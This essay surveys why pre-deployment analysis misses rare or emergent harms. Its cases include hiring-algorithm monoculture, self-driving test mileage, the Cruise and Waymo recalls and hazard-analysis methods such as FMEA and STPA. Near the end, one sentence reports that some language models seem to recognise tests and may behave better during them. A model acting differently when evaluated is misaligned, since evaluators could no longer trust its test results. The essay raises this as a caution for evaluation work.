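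People described the effects of monoculture before anyone measured them at scale. In 2016 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another rejected and who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. The pymetrics records begin in 2018. Kleinberg and Raghavan published their model in January 2021. In 2022, Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman warned of systemic exclusion, and Bommasani and others predicted that shared algorithms would produce the same outcomes for the same people. The data supporting this prediction appeared in 2026.

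In 2019, Europe's society for gastrointestinal endoscopy gave doctors a similar warning about possible loss of skill. The Polish clinics installed the software two years later. It is still unclear whether the warning was right.

A fair test of the theory of monoculture, as with the Dutch and British warnings, must also count the predictions that failed. The theory correctly predicted that rejections would cluster. Some of its supporters also assumed that more people would end up with no opportunity, but Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of jobs gives good reason to doubt this. None of the early work could have predicted the size of the effect, such as the 25 applications that a pymetrics applicant would need.

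The kind of harm is therefore easier to predict than its size, timing or victims. The urn model of police patrols likewise can't show which of two equal neighbourhoods will end up with more patrols. Predicting the kind of harm is still useful because people can then work out what to measure. Pymetrics, unlike its clients, could have counted systemic rejections at any time from its own database. In the terms used earlier, the harm was overlooked, at least after the theory appeared in 2021.

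Paz's own recommendations also count against the strongest version of the argument. They include simulating how companies and users might respond to a policy before it takes effect, to reveal unintended consequences and emergent patterns. This would be pointless if such patterns were unpredictable in principle. Paz values simulation for exploring possibilities, though, and doesn't expect it to produce accurate forecasts.

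The argument still holds in practice because there are too many combinations to test. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 20 parts can form more than a million combinations. Analysts therefore need a theory of which ones matter. Monoculture was a good candidate for such a theory because the reasoning was simple and the farming analogy was familiar. There may be no such theory for harms that depend on an unusual combination of four or five parts, and the successes described here are weak evidence of how many of those harms exist.

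The other difficulty that remains is that institutions adapt, as employers did to New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The law called for bias audits, but employers had discretion over whether it covered them, and researchers cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that this discretion limited the law's effect. Nobody could have predicted the employers' response by testing the software, but a regulator might have predicted it by asking what an employer would gain from deciding that the law applied.

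## Severe failures too rare for testing to find

Some harmful combinations of events occur only once in millions of uses, so a test of the whole system will probably not include one. Testers will therefore often find no failures even when the system is dangerous.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

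(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a hospital that has used a dosing program 300 times without an error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. It can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a program with that error rate would still get through 300 uses without an error 22% of the time. Testers need about three million uses, by the same rule, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million uses.

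*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

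Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
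| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate from human driving also changes during a long test. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish a self-driving car's death rate before release, though it can provide some useful evidence about crashes.

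### What the calculation assumes

Test miles are not independent if they repeat the same conditions. If a fleet drives every stretch of road 100 times in much the same traffic, and the software reacts the same way each time, its 275 million miles contain only about 2.75 million different ones. The upper limit on the death rate is then 100 times higher.

Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop pointed out that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to check the crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A fleet that isn't driven in snow provides no evidence about driving in snow. As with small groups of patients, each rare condition needs enough cases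 of its own. Tests of a car's behaviour around school buses should count encounters with stopped buses rather than miles. Showing that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a mistake.

The assumption that the software stays the same fails most often. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A software release used for seven weeks therefore covers about 14 million miles. Even if nobody dies in that time, the upper limit on the estimated death rate is 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the rate for human drivers.

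Restarting the mileage count at zero after every update is too strict, since most of the software carries over. But engineers can't use mileage from the old version to show that a change has left the rest of the system's behaviour intact, so they have to establish that in some other way.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the car set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

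The car was pulling over to get out of the traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors, and an error in the car's map also contributed. The car stopped only because a wheel began to spin against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

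California's regulators had allowed Cruise to run cars without a safety driver and to charge for rides. The recall covers software going back to October 2021, so the fault had gone undetected through two years of use. After the crash, Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would have needed to drive 30 to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

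Cruise could have prevented the dragging without predicting this exact chain of events, though some staff called it unrealistic, even an "insane hypothetical", to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have let a person look first. Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, since earlier breakdowns had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman knew the outcome, which can make any precaution look obvious, but this rule doesn't depend on the details of the accident, so Cruise could have foreseen the harm.

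The car made another mistake besides pulling over. It had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan but didn't account for the possibility that they would collide. It could still have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

Cruise wrote a software update that it reported would have kept the car stationary, and installed it in test cars with human supervisors. By January 2025 the company had ceased operations and none of its software was running on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). So nobody found out whether the update would have worked in driverless service. Confirming by mileage that it did would again have taken 30 to 300 million miles.

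A single accident may be the only evidence of a failure this rare, so an incomplete report is especially damaging. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator. The company later admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and it accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account.

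Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the road. According to Waymo, the feature had caused no such trouble before, and improving prediction normally helps. The fault came from combining the two, as with OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, which each looked beneficial alone. The recall report doesn't describe what tests the August release had passed. Earlier versions had driven more than 100 million miles, but without the new prediction method.

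Waymo found the problem quickly compared with how long it took to find the problems in the hospital and benefits systems. The release went into wide use in mid-September, and the company's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

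The first repair did not end the violations. The Austin school district had reported 19 by late November, and Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, put the total at 24 in January. By then Waymo had also tested its software using the district's own buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A pause would have prevented violations during those hours whatever the cause of the fault, but it would also have left people without Waymo's taxis.

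One of the January cases had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the road, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer from the worker, whose job was to catch the software's errors.

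The August release may not explain every earlier case either. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. That period starts three months before the release, so Waymo's account is incomplete if any of the nine happened in May.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator noted that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight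 months without a citation is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and police can cite a car only if a camera or witness records the violation. Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but that figure is too vague to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

Two more recalls followed that month, covering all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that California had barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into active construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway trips across the country while it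 worked on a repair. The update for hand signals was already in place. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

### The overall crash record

A car can have these failures and still be much safer than a human driver on average. By Waymo's figures in December 2025, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's claim of a twelvefold reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. In November 2026, Waymo still maintained that its cars outperform comparable human drivers.

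Waymo has a stake in these comparisons, and they depend on matching its cars with human drivers on similar roads. But the differences are too large to be due to chance. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 77 reported injuries in 100 million miles, so an 80% reduction would leave about 15. The same distance provides little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have about one, and a fleet with the same death rate would have none about a third of the time.

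The harm from a rare fault may also be small compared with the average gain. A car with 80% fewer injuries would avoid about 62 per 100 million miles. A fault like Cruise's would add between one and ten, by the company's own estimate, so the car would still be safer overall. But the average doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits, and they may be different people. Adults in other cars might get most of the benefit while children at bus stops face a new risk.

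Waymo and human drivers are harder to compare on a single kind of event. Waymo says it does better than human drivers around school buses, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That is far more than Waymo's two dozen, but there are also far more human drivers, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered. Human drivers clearly do break this law often, and in the January case five other vehicles passed the same bus.

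A single collision can also count in a car's favour. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company reported that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That estimate assumes the human was approaching at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in those conditions.

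### Evidence besides test driving

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats mileage as the only thing known about a car. But developers can combine mileage with engineering analysis, simulation and records of near misses, though each of these needs its own assumptions.

Near misses are far more common than accidents. NHTSA's file on Cruise contained 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions, so an analyst studying the conflicts has over 200 times as many cases. Studying near misses helps if they have the same causes as accidents. It would have helped with the Cruise car's late braking, but not with the dragging, because analysts can't learn from a near miss what a car would do after running someone over.

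Simulation can produce rare events on demand. Cruise took three weeks of simulation and data review to estimate how often its fault would recur. A test fleet of 100 cars would have needed years to do the same. But by then the company knew which accident to simulate. The simulator must also reproduce whatever causes the failure, such as sensors that can't detect what is under the car. Cruise's estimate spanned a tenfold range, which shows how rough such figures can be.

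In a Bayesian analysis, an analyst uses the engineering evidence to judge how probable each failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with the driving record. Suppose a car is either safe, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, with 5. A safe car has a 78% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death, and a dangerous one has an 8% chance. After such a record, someone who had been 90% sure that the car was safe should be 99% sure, while someone who had been 50% sure should be only 90% sure.

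The method can therefore justify high confidence after far fewer than 275 million miles, but that confidence comes largely from what the person believed beforehand. It also works best for ruling out cars that are far too dangerous. If the dangerous car had 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 5, the same clean record would raise the first person's confidence only from 90% to 94%.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way defends the approach as more realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. An analyst also has to think of a failure before giving it a probability. If Cruise's engineers had dismissed the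 accident as an insane hypothetical, they would have given it a starting probability close to zero, and millions of miles without such an accident would only have confirmed their view.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Tests of language models involve far fewer trials than test driving. They also often give a model only one try at each question, so they don't measure how reliably it would answer the same question again.

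Two models can both score 97% when tested once on each question, even though one always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the other has a 3% chance of error on every try at every question. If each model gets five tries at every question and all five must be right, the first still scores 97% but the second drops to 86%. Users can learn which questions the first model gets wrong and avoid asking them. The second model can get any question wrong, and someone who asks it the same question 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

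By the rule of three, a model that answered all 600 test questions correctly on one try could still be wrong about once in every 200 questions of the same kind.

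## Methods for listing possible harms in advance

Testers can use a simulation or a larger sample to look for a rare failure only after someone has thought of it. Developers therefore need a list, before launch, of what could go wrong. A good list includes the harms that later happen, but much of the research on such lists measures whether the listed harms sound plausible, which is easier to assess.

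### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) take the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It means imagining the future in too little detail to capture its complexity. Clarke contrasted it with a failure of nerve, which stops people from imagining entirely new technologies. Boyarskaya and colleagues think excitement about AI has made failures of nerve less of a worry, while failures of imagination matter more because research now reaches users so quickly. One of their examples is software that developers built to classify product reviews as positive or negative and others later used to predict suicidal intent.

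In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to describe the possible good and bad consequences of their work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, describe this as a response to growing awareness of algorithmic harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of that year's papers. Some authors counted only benefits to companies and governments, or treated harm as something that happens in wars and disasters. Others blamed any harm on future users or the engineers who would apply the method. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative consequences for society. In better statements, authors named several affected groups and admitted what they didn't know. The 35 papers were the ones already online before a workshop deadline,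 so they don't show how common each habit is.

Often nobody tries to imagine the consequences. Do and Jiang (2023, *That's important, but*) interviewed 20 computer science researchers, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. This was mainly because they had no formal process for it and because academia rewards fast progress and publication.

People whose job is to assess these risks try to list possible harms in advance, though not very systematically. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 of them at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). They usually started by brainstorming and reading about similar technologies, though many had less time to read than they wanted. One asked how to find risks that "I just am currently unaware of". After launch, they had no rigorous way to find such harms themselves and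 relied on reports from users, journalists or outside auditors.

A checklist would make listing harms more systematic, but Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that a general checklist ignores differences between systems and can narrow the range of harms people think of. Safety engineers have methods in which analysts build a new list for each system.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into parts and considers how each could fail. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. The analysts work through these steps:

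1. List everything the system must do, or every step of a process.
2. List the ways each item could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the checks that might catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect, from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
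7. Plan a response to each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* gives examples from lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where staff take images to check the patient's position. If they fail to take images that a doctor has requested, the beam may be off target. The analysts scored this human error 4 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, since a weekly review might catch it. The product of these scores, called the risk priority number, is 64. A software bug that corrupts the treatment plan scored only 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, because the machine can't deliver a corrupted plan.

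Multiplying the scores can push rare disasters down the list. A failure with the maximum severity of 10, an occurrence score of 1 and a detection score of 6 gets 60, so it would rank below the missed images.

FMEA is also a poor fit for harms that occur when every part works. The computer counted five years for the liver score, as its designers intended, so the five-year limit wasn't a malfunction. A team could list "the target doesn't match the aim" as a design failure, but none of the seven steps leads them to.

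### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer method for finding harms that come from interactions between parts. Analysts have used it in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme. They treat a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or machines. Each controller acts on something and receives feedback about the result, as when a driver presses the brake and watches the speedometer. The method has four steps, illustrated here with a short exercise on the liver score.

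The analysts list the people with a stake in the system and what each could lose. For the liver score, the losses include the death of a patient who could have had a transplant, the years of life that a different choice of recipient would have gained, and the unfair exclusion of a group of patients. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that a patient who needs a liver gets no offers for years. Another is that livers repeatedly go to patients who would benefit less than others on the list.

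The analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, showing who controls what. The scheme's advisers set the formula, a computer uses it to rank patients, and staff offer the liver to the patient ranked first. National figures on deaths, survival and offers go back to the advisers. Patients' test results go into the ranking, but patients and their doctors have no way to challenge the ranking.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the drawing, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, do it wrongly or do it at the wrong time.

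**Causes.** They then work out what could cause each unsafe action. The table shows the results of these last two steps for four actions.

| Control action | When it is unsafe | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The computer ranks a young patient | The patient has decades to gain but ranks below someone with a few years to gain | The score counts only five years |
| The computer ranks a patient with liver cancer | The patient ranks below an otherwise identical patient without a tumour | Developers fitted separate formulas to different groups of people |
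| A doctor asks for an exception | The doctor has no way to ask | The scheme has no appeals process |
| The advisers correct the formula | The correction comes years late | National totals hide the fault, or the software is slow to change |

The analysts would very probably have found the missing appeals process, because their diagram would have had no arrow from patients back to the people who set the formula. They would probably have found the five-year limit too, because they would have listed lost years of life as a harm and then had to ask how the ranking could cause it. It is less certain that they would have found the cancer fault, because the exercise would have led them to ask whether the score might rank cancer patients too low, but wouldn't have given them the answer.

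This exercise is much easier now than it would have been before the launch in 2018. The table has rows for young patients and cancer because both faults are now known. An analyst checking each of the 28 facts in the formula at the time would have listed age as one of 28 entries, alongside many suspicions that came to nothing. The patient group's warning in 2015 is better evidence than this table that people could have found the five-year limit.

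STPA also doesn't measure how large an effect is. Analysts could have listed the five-year limit and judged it minor, as the developers may have done. A fairer trial would be to give the original documents of several old systems to analysts who don't know what happened, then count how many of the real faults they list and how many false ones.

### What practitioners thought of the two methods

Rismani and colleagues introduced both methods to the 30 people they interviewed, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Each introduction took about five minutes and the discussion about ten. The participants strongly agreed that the methods would give their work a useful structure. Several noted that FMEA has no step for considering how people interact with a model. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose.

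They also expected practical problems, because a model used in many products has no single setting to analyse and large models have no clear internal parts to list. Some doubted they could draw sensible boundaries around a social system. One researcher had found it hard to get colleagues to write down a model of the whole system, which STPA requires. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

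These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody in the study carried out a full analysis. The impressions show that practitioners would welcome the methods, but not whether the methods find harms in machine learning systems. An earlier study with eight participants, which Rismani and colleagues cite, concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. Neither method can settle whether anyone should build a system at all. The interviewers' example is software that guesses people's gender, which either method could make only marginally safer.

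### Software that suggests harms

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to list possible harms much faster. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested an early tool, AHA!, on five imagined systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease. The tool makes a grid with a row for each kind of person affected and a column for each kind of error. For each cell, it generates the start of a story, such as one in which the system judges a qualified applicant to be unqualified, and a question about how that person might be harmed. Ninety-eight paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 completed the stories.

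This produced 4,113 examples, and the researchers judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not really harms. For the diagnosis system, the online workers' answers covered an average of 8.2 different types of harm per affected group, and GPT-3's covered 7.7. Together they covered 11. Some of that gain is expected, because the combined list had about twice as many answers. A fairer comparison would have collected as many answers from one source as the two gave together.

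The researchers described some errors as happening once and others as happening repeatedly, but this made no significant difference to the types of harm participants suggested. They point out that the wording barely changed, from "a post" to "posts", so participants may not have noticed. Still, anyone using such a tool for a long-running system would need to ask explicitly what happens when the same error recurs for five years.

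Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI. All of them found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. They disagreed about whether teams should look at the tool's list before or after making their own. They also said that teams using the tool would have the demanding task of reviewing harms instead of the problem of thinking them up. The tool gives roughly 820 examples per system, so reviewing them at one minute each would take almost 14 hours.

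*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) is a later framework that links harms to their sources in a model's development. The researchers wrote short scenarios about diagnosis and hiring, each with one of five problems, such as unrepresentative data or a poor stand-in for the intended quantity. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students from two European universities read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

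Respondents most often expected patients to suffer harm to their health and well-being, and job applicants to lose opportunities. Tantalaki and colleagues then tested whether the expected harms depended on which problem the system had. The difference was significant at the usual 5% level in only one of eight comparisons, the one for groups of marginalised patients. Four others were significant at a looser 10% level, which the researchers call exploratory. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without any violence, so some may have misunderstood the categories.

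Because respondents chose from a fixed list, ECHO can't reveal a kind of harm that the list lacks. Its categories are also broad. In the diagnosis scenario about a poor stand-in, 63% of respondents expected patients' health and well-being to suffer. The same answer about the liver score would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown which patients would suffer or why.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) present a tool that ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to a new product that a user describes. They built it from 2,034 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database of controversies about AI and automation, and 10,443 product listings. For an email marketing service, the tool suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. For the same service, a simpler tool that only matched the wording of descriptions suggested a case in which Amazon's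 Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

The language model GPT-4o compared the two tools' suggestions and picked those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86%. For products listed after the ones used in training, it picked RiskLens in 128 of 150 pairs, or 85%. But the researchers had trained RiskLens on relevance scores from GPT-4o, so these figures partly measure how well RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 pairs and made the same choice as GPT-4o in 86% of them.

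The researchers also asked 21 people, mostly students and researchers familiar with AI, to plan how they would assess a product's risks, once before using RiskLens and once after. The participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 scales. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RiskLens and how much from having a second attempt.

### Plausible harms and harms that happen

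None of these results shows whether the suggested harms occur. Suppose a system causes ten kinds of harm after launch. Beforehand, one tool listed 500 plausible harms, including three of the ten, and another listed 20, including six. The first tool would score higher on quantity and variety, but the second would have been far more useful.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' FMEA lists of what could go wrong with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, against incidents that staff reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents suitable for the comparison, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. The nine they had missed were ordinary mistakes. Seven involved doses that patients never received, and in the other two the chart gave the wrong route for the drug.

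The lung radiotherapy centre did about as well, anticipating 25 of 38 incidents (66%) in its analysis. Both samples are small, and the antibiotic result is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 77%. If some team members already knew about the incidents, the figures overstate their foresight. The teams were also analysing treatments that hospitals had given for years, so people listing the harms of a new kind of system would probably do worse.

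The antibiotic teams were less successful at judging how often failures happen. Their probability scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. Staff don't report every mistake, which may partly explain the mismatch. But if the scores are unreliable, so are the risk priority numbers, and a team that works only on the failures with the highest numbers may neglect a common one, even though it is on the team's list.

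Researchers could test the AI tools in the same way. RiskLens already lists products up to October 2024 and incidents up to June 2026. Its developers could record the tool's suggestions for the older products, then check which of those products later failed in the suggested ways. Their test on newer products instead measured whether GPT-4o still preferred the tool's suggestions. The tools also relied on models that are now old. A newer model might well write better lists, but showing that would require the same comparison with real incidents.

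People can improve an incomplete list of possible harms while a system is in use. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which a safety officer compared staff incident reports with the existing analysis to find failures it did not include.

### What incident databases leave out

Records of past harm make speculation about future harm less vague. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) used them to identify which ideas for AI systems are likely to fail, before anyone builds them. They collected 478 cases of harm from databases and grouped similar ones, which left 261. They then added 513 other examples of AI in use to cover systems outside those databases. The seven charts they drew up from all 774 compare how well a model needs to perform with how well it realistically can. They applied the charts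 to six cases, which demonstrates the method but does not test its predictions.

Incident databases can also reveal causes of harm that a team has overlooked. According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), unreliable models contributed to more than half of the incidents in one database. Irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance contributed to 30.9%, and 15.1% involved both kinds of failure. A team that tests only the model would therefore miss a large share of the recorded problems.

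But these percentages describe only published incidents. Until the press investigated the liver score, a search of such incidents would have found nothing about it. Harms that stay hidden for years are the most likely to be missing. The number of records is also a poor guide to trends. The RiskLens collection has 346 incidents from its first 18 months and 1,688 from the next 20, but the increase could come from more harm, more press coverage or more thorough collection.

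*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses "Lucretius problem" to mean the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. It covers catastrophes from the most advanced AI, which may have no precedent. It proposes that one group regularly invent detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such scenarios can add events that no database contains, but estimating their probability still requires judgement.

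### Asking the people affected

People who will live with a system's decisions can notice harms that its developers don't, as the British patient group did. Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that developers should ask these people what they think, not merely imagine it, including people whom a system rates or ranks even if they never use it. ECHO's developers call their method participatory but acknowledge that their students mostly weren't the patients, applicants or hospital managers in the scenarios.

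Consultation takes time and money. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted to work with affected communities, but could do so only when resources allowed. They had to find the right people, explain the system to them and help them think about its risks. Consultation also can't reveal faults that the people harmed can't see, such as the liver scheme's separate formula for cancer patients.

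The interviews suggest several reasons why even a correct warning may change nothing. Risk assessors often work outside the product team and may have no power to act on what they find. In some companies, ethics reviews are optional. Managers judge product teams on what they launch, so a warning that delays a launch counts against the team. Some fixes take months or years. Assessors often can't say whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely, which makes it hard to weigh against a fixed launch date.

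Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the 1980s: nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. The patient group did foresee the need while the liver score was still easy to change, but it could not yet point to patients who had been harmed. An organisation could make such warnings harder to ignore by requiring a named person to answer each one in writing, with an estimate of the problem's effect. For the five-year limit, the estimate would have meant calculating scores for a few imaginary patients of different ages.

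## What analysis before deployment can and cannot establish

Suppose an organisation has listed the harms it can think of, tested for each one and found nothing serious. Its managers may conclude that the system is safe to launch. The case against that conclusion has four steps:

1. Analysis before deployment finds only harms that someone lists or that a test happens to sample.
2. Some severe harms depend on conditions that exist only once a system is in use, so no earlier test can sample them.
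3. Nobody can show that a list of such harms is complete.
4. A clean analysis therefore can't show that severe harm is absent.

The third step of the argument is necessary because people can sometimes reason out what they can't yet test. For example, critics of shared hiring software predicted, years before anyone had the data, that rejections would cluster on the same applicants.

### How well the premises hold

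Analysis finds, almost by definition, only the harms that analysts list or that appear in the cases they sample. But designers can sometimes prevent a harm they foresee without listing everything that could cause it. For example, an insulin pump with a fixed limit on the hourly dose can't deliver a massive overdose, whichever software fault might have caused one. Such limits are easier to build for a dose or a speed than for the unfairness of a ranking.

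The possible harms of a general-purpose model are harder to list than those of a system with one job, because what the model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect it to and what other companies build on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk standards date from before such models, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

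A small trial can recreate many conditions of real use, such as incomplete records and busy staff, so it can reveal harms that depend on them. It can't reveal harms that appear only when many organisations use a system, or only after years of use. One employer's trial of a hiring model couldn't have revealed that some applicants would be rejected by ten employers, and a three-month trial can't show how five years of using a tool will affect doctors' skills. Some recent language models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind won't strengthen it.

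The hospital teams described earlier missed more than a third of the incidents that staff reported, even though the treatments were familiar.

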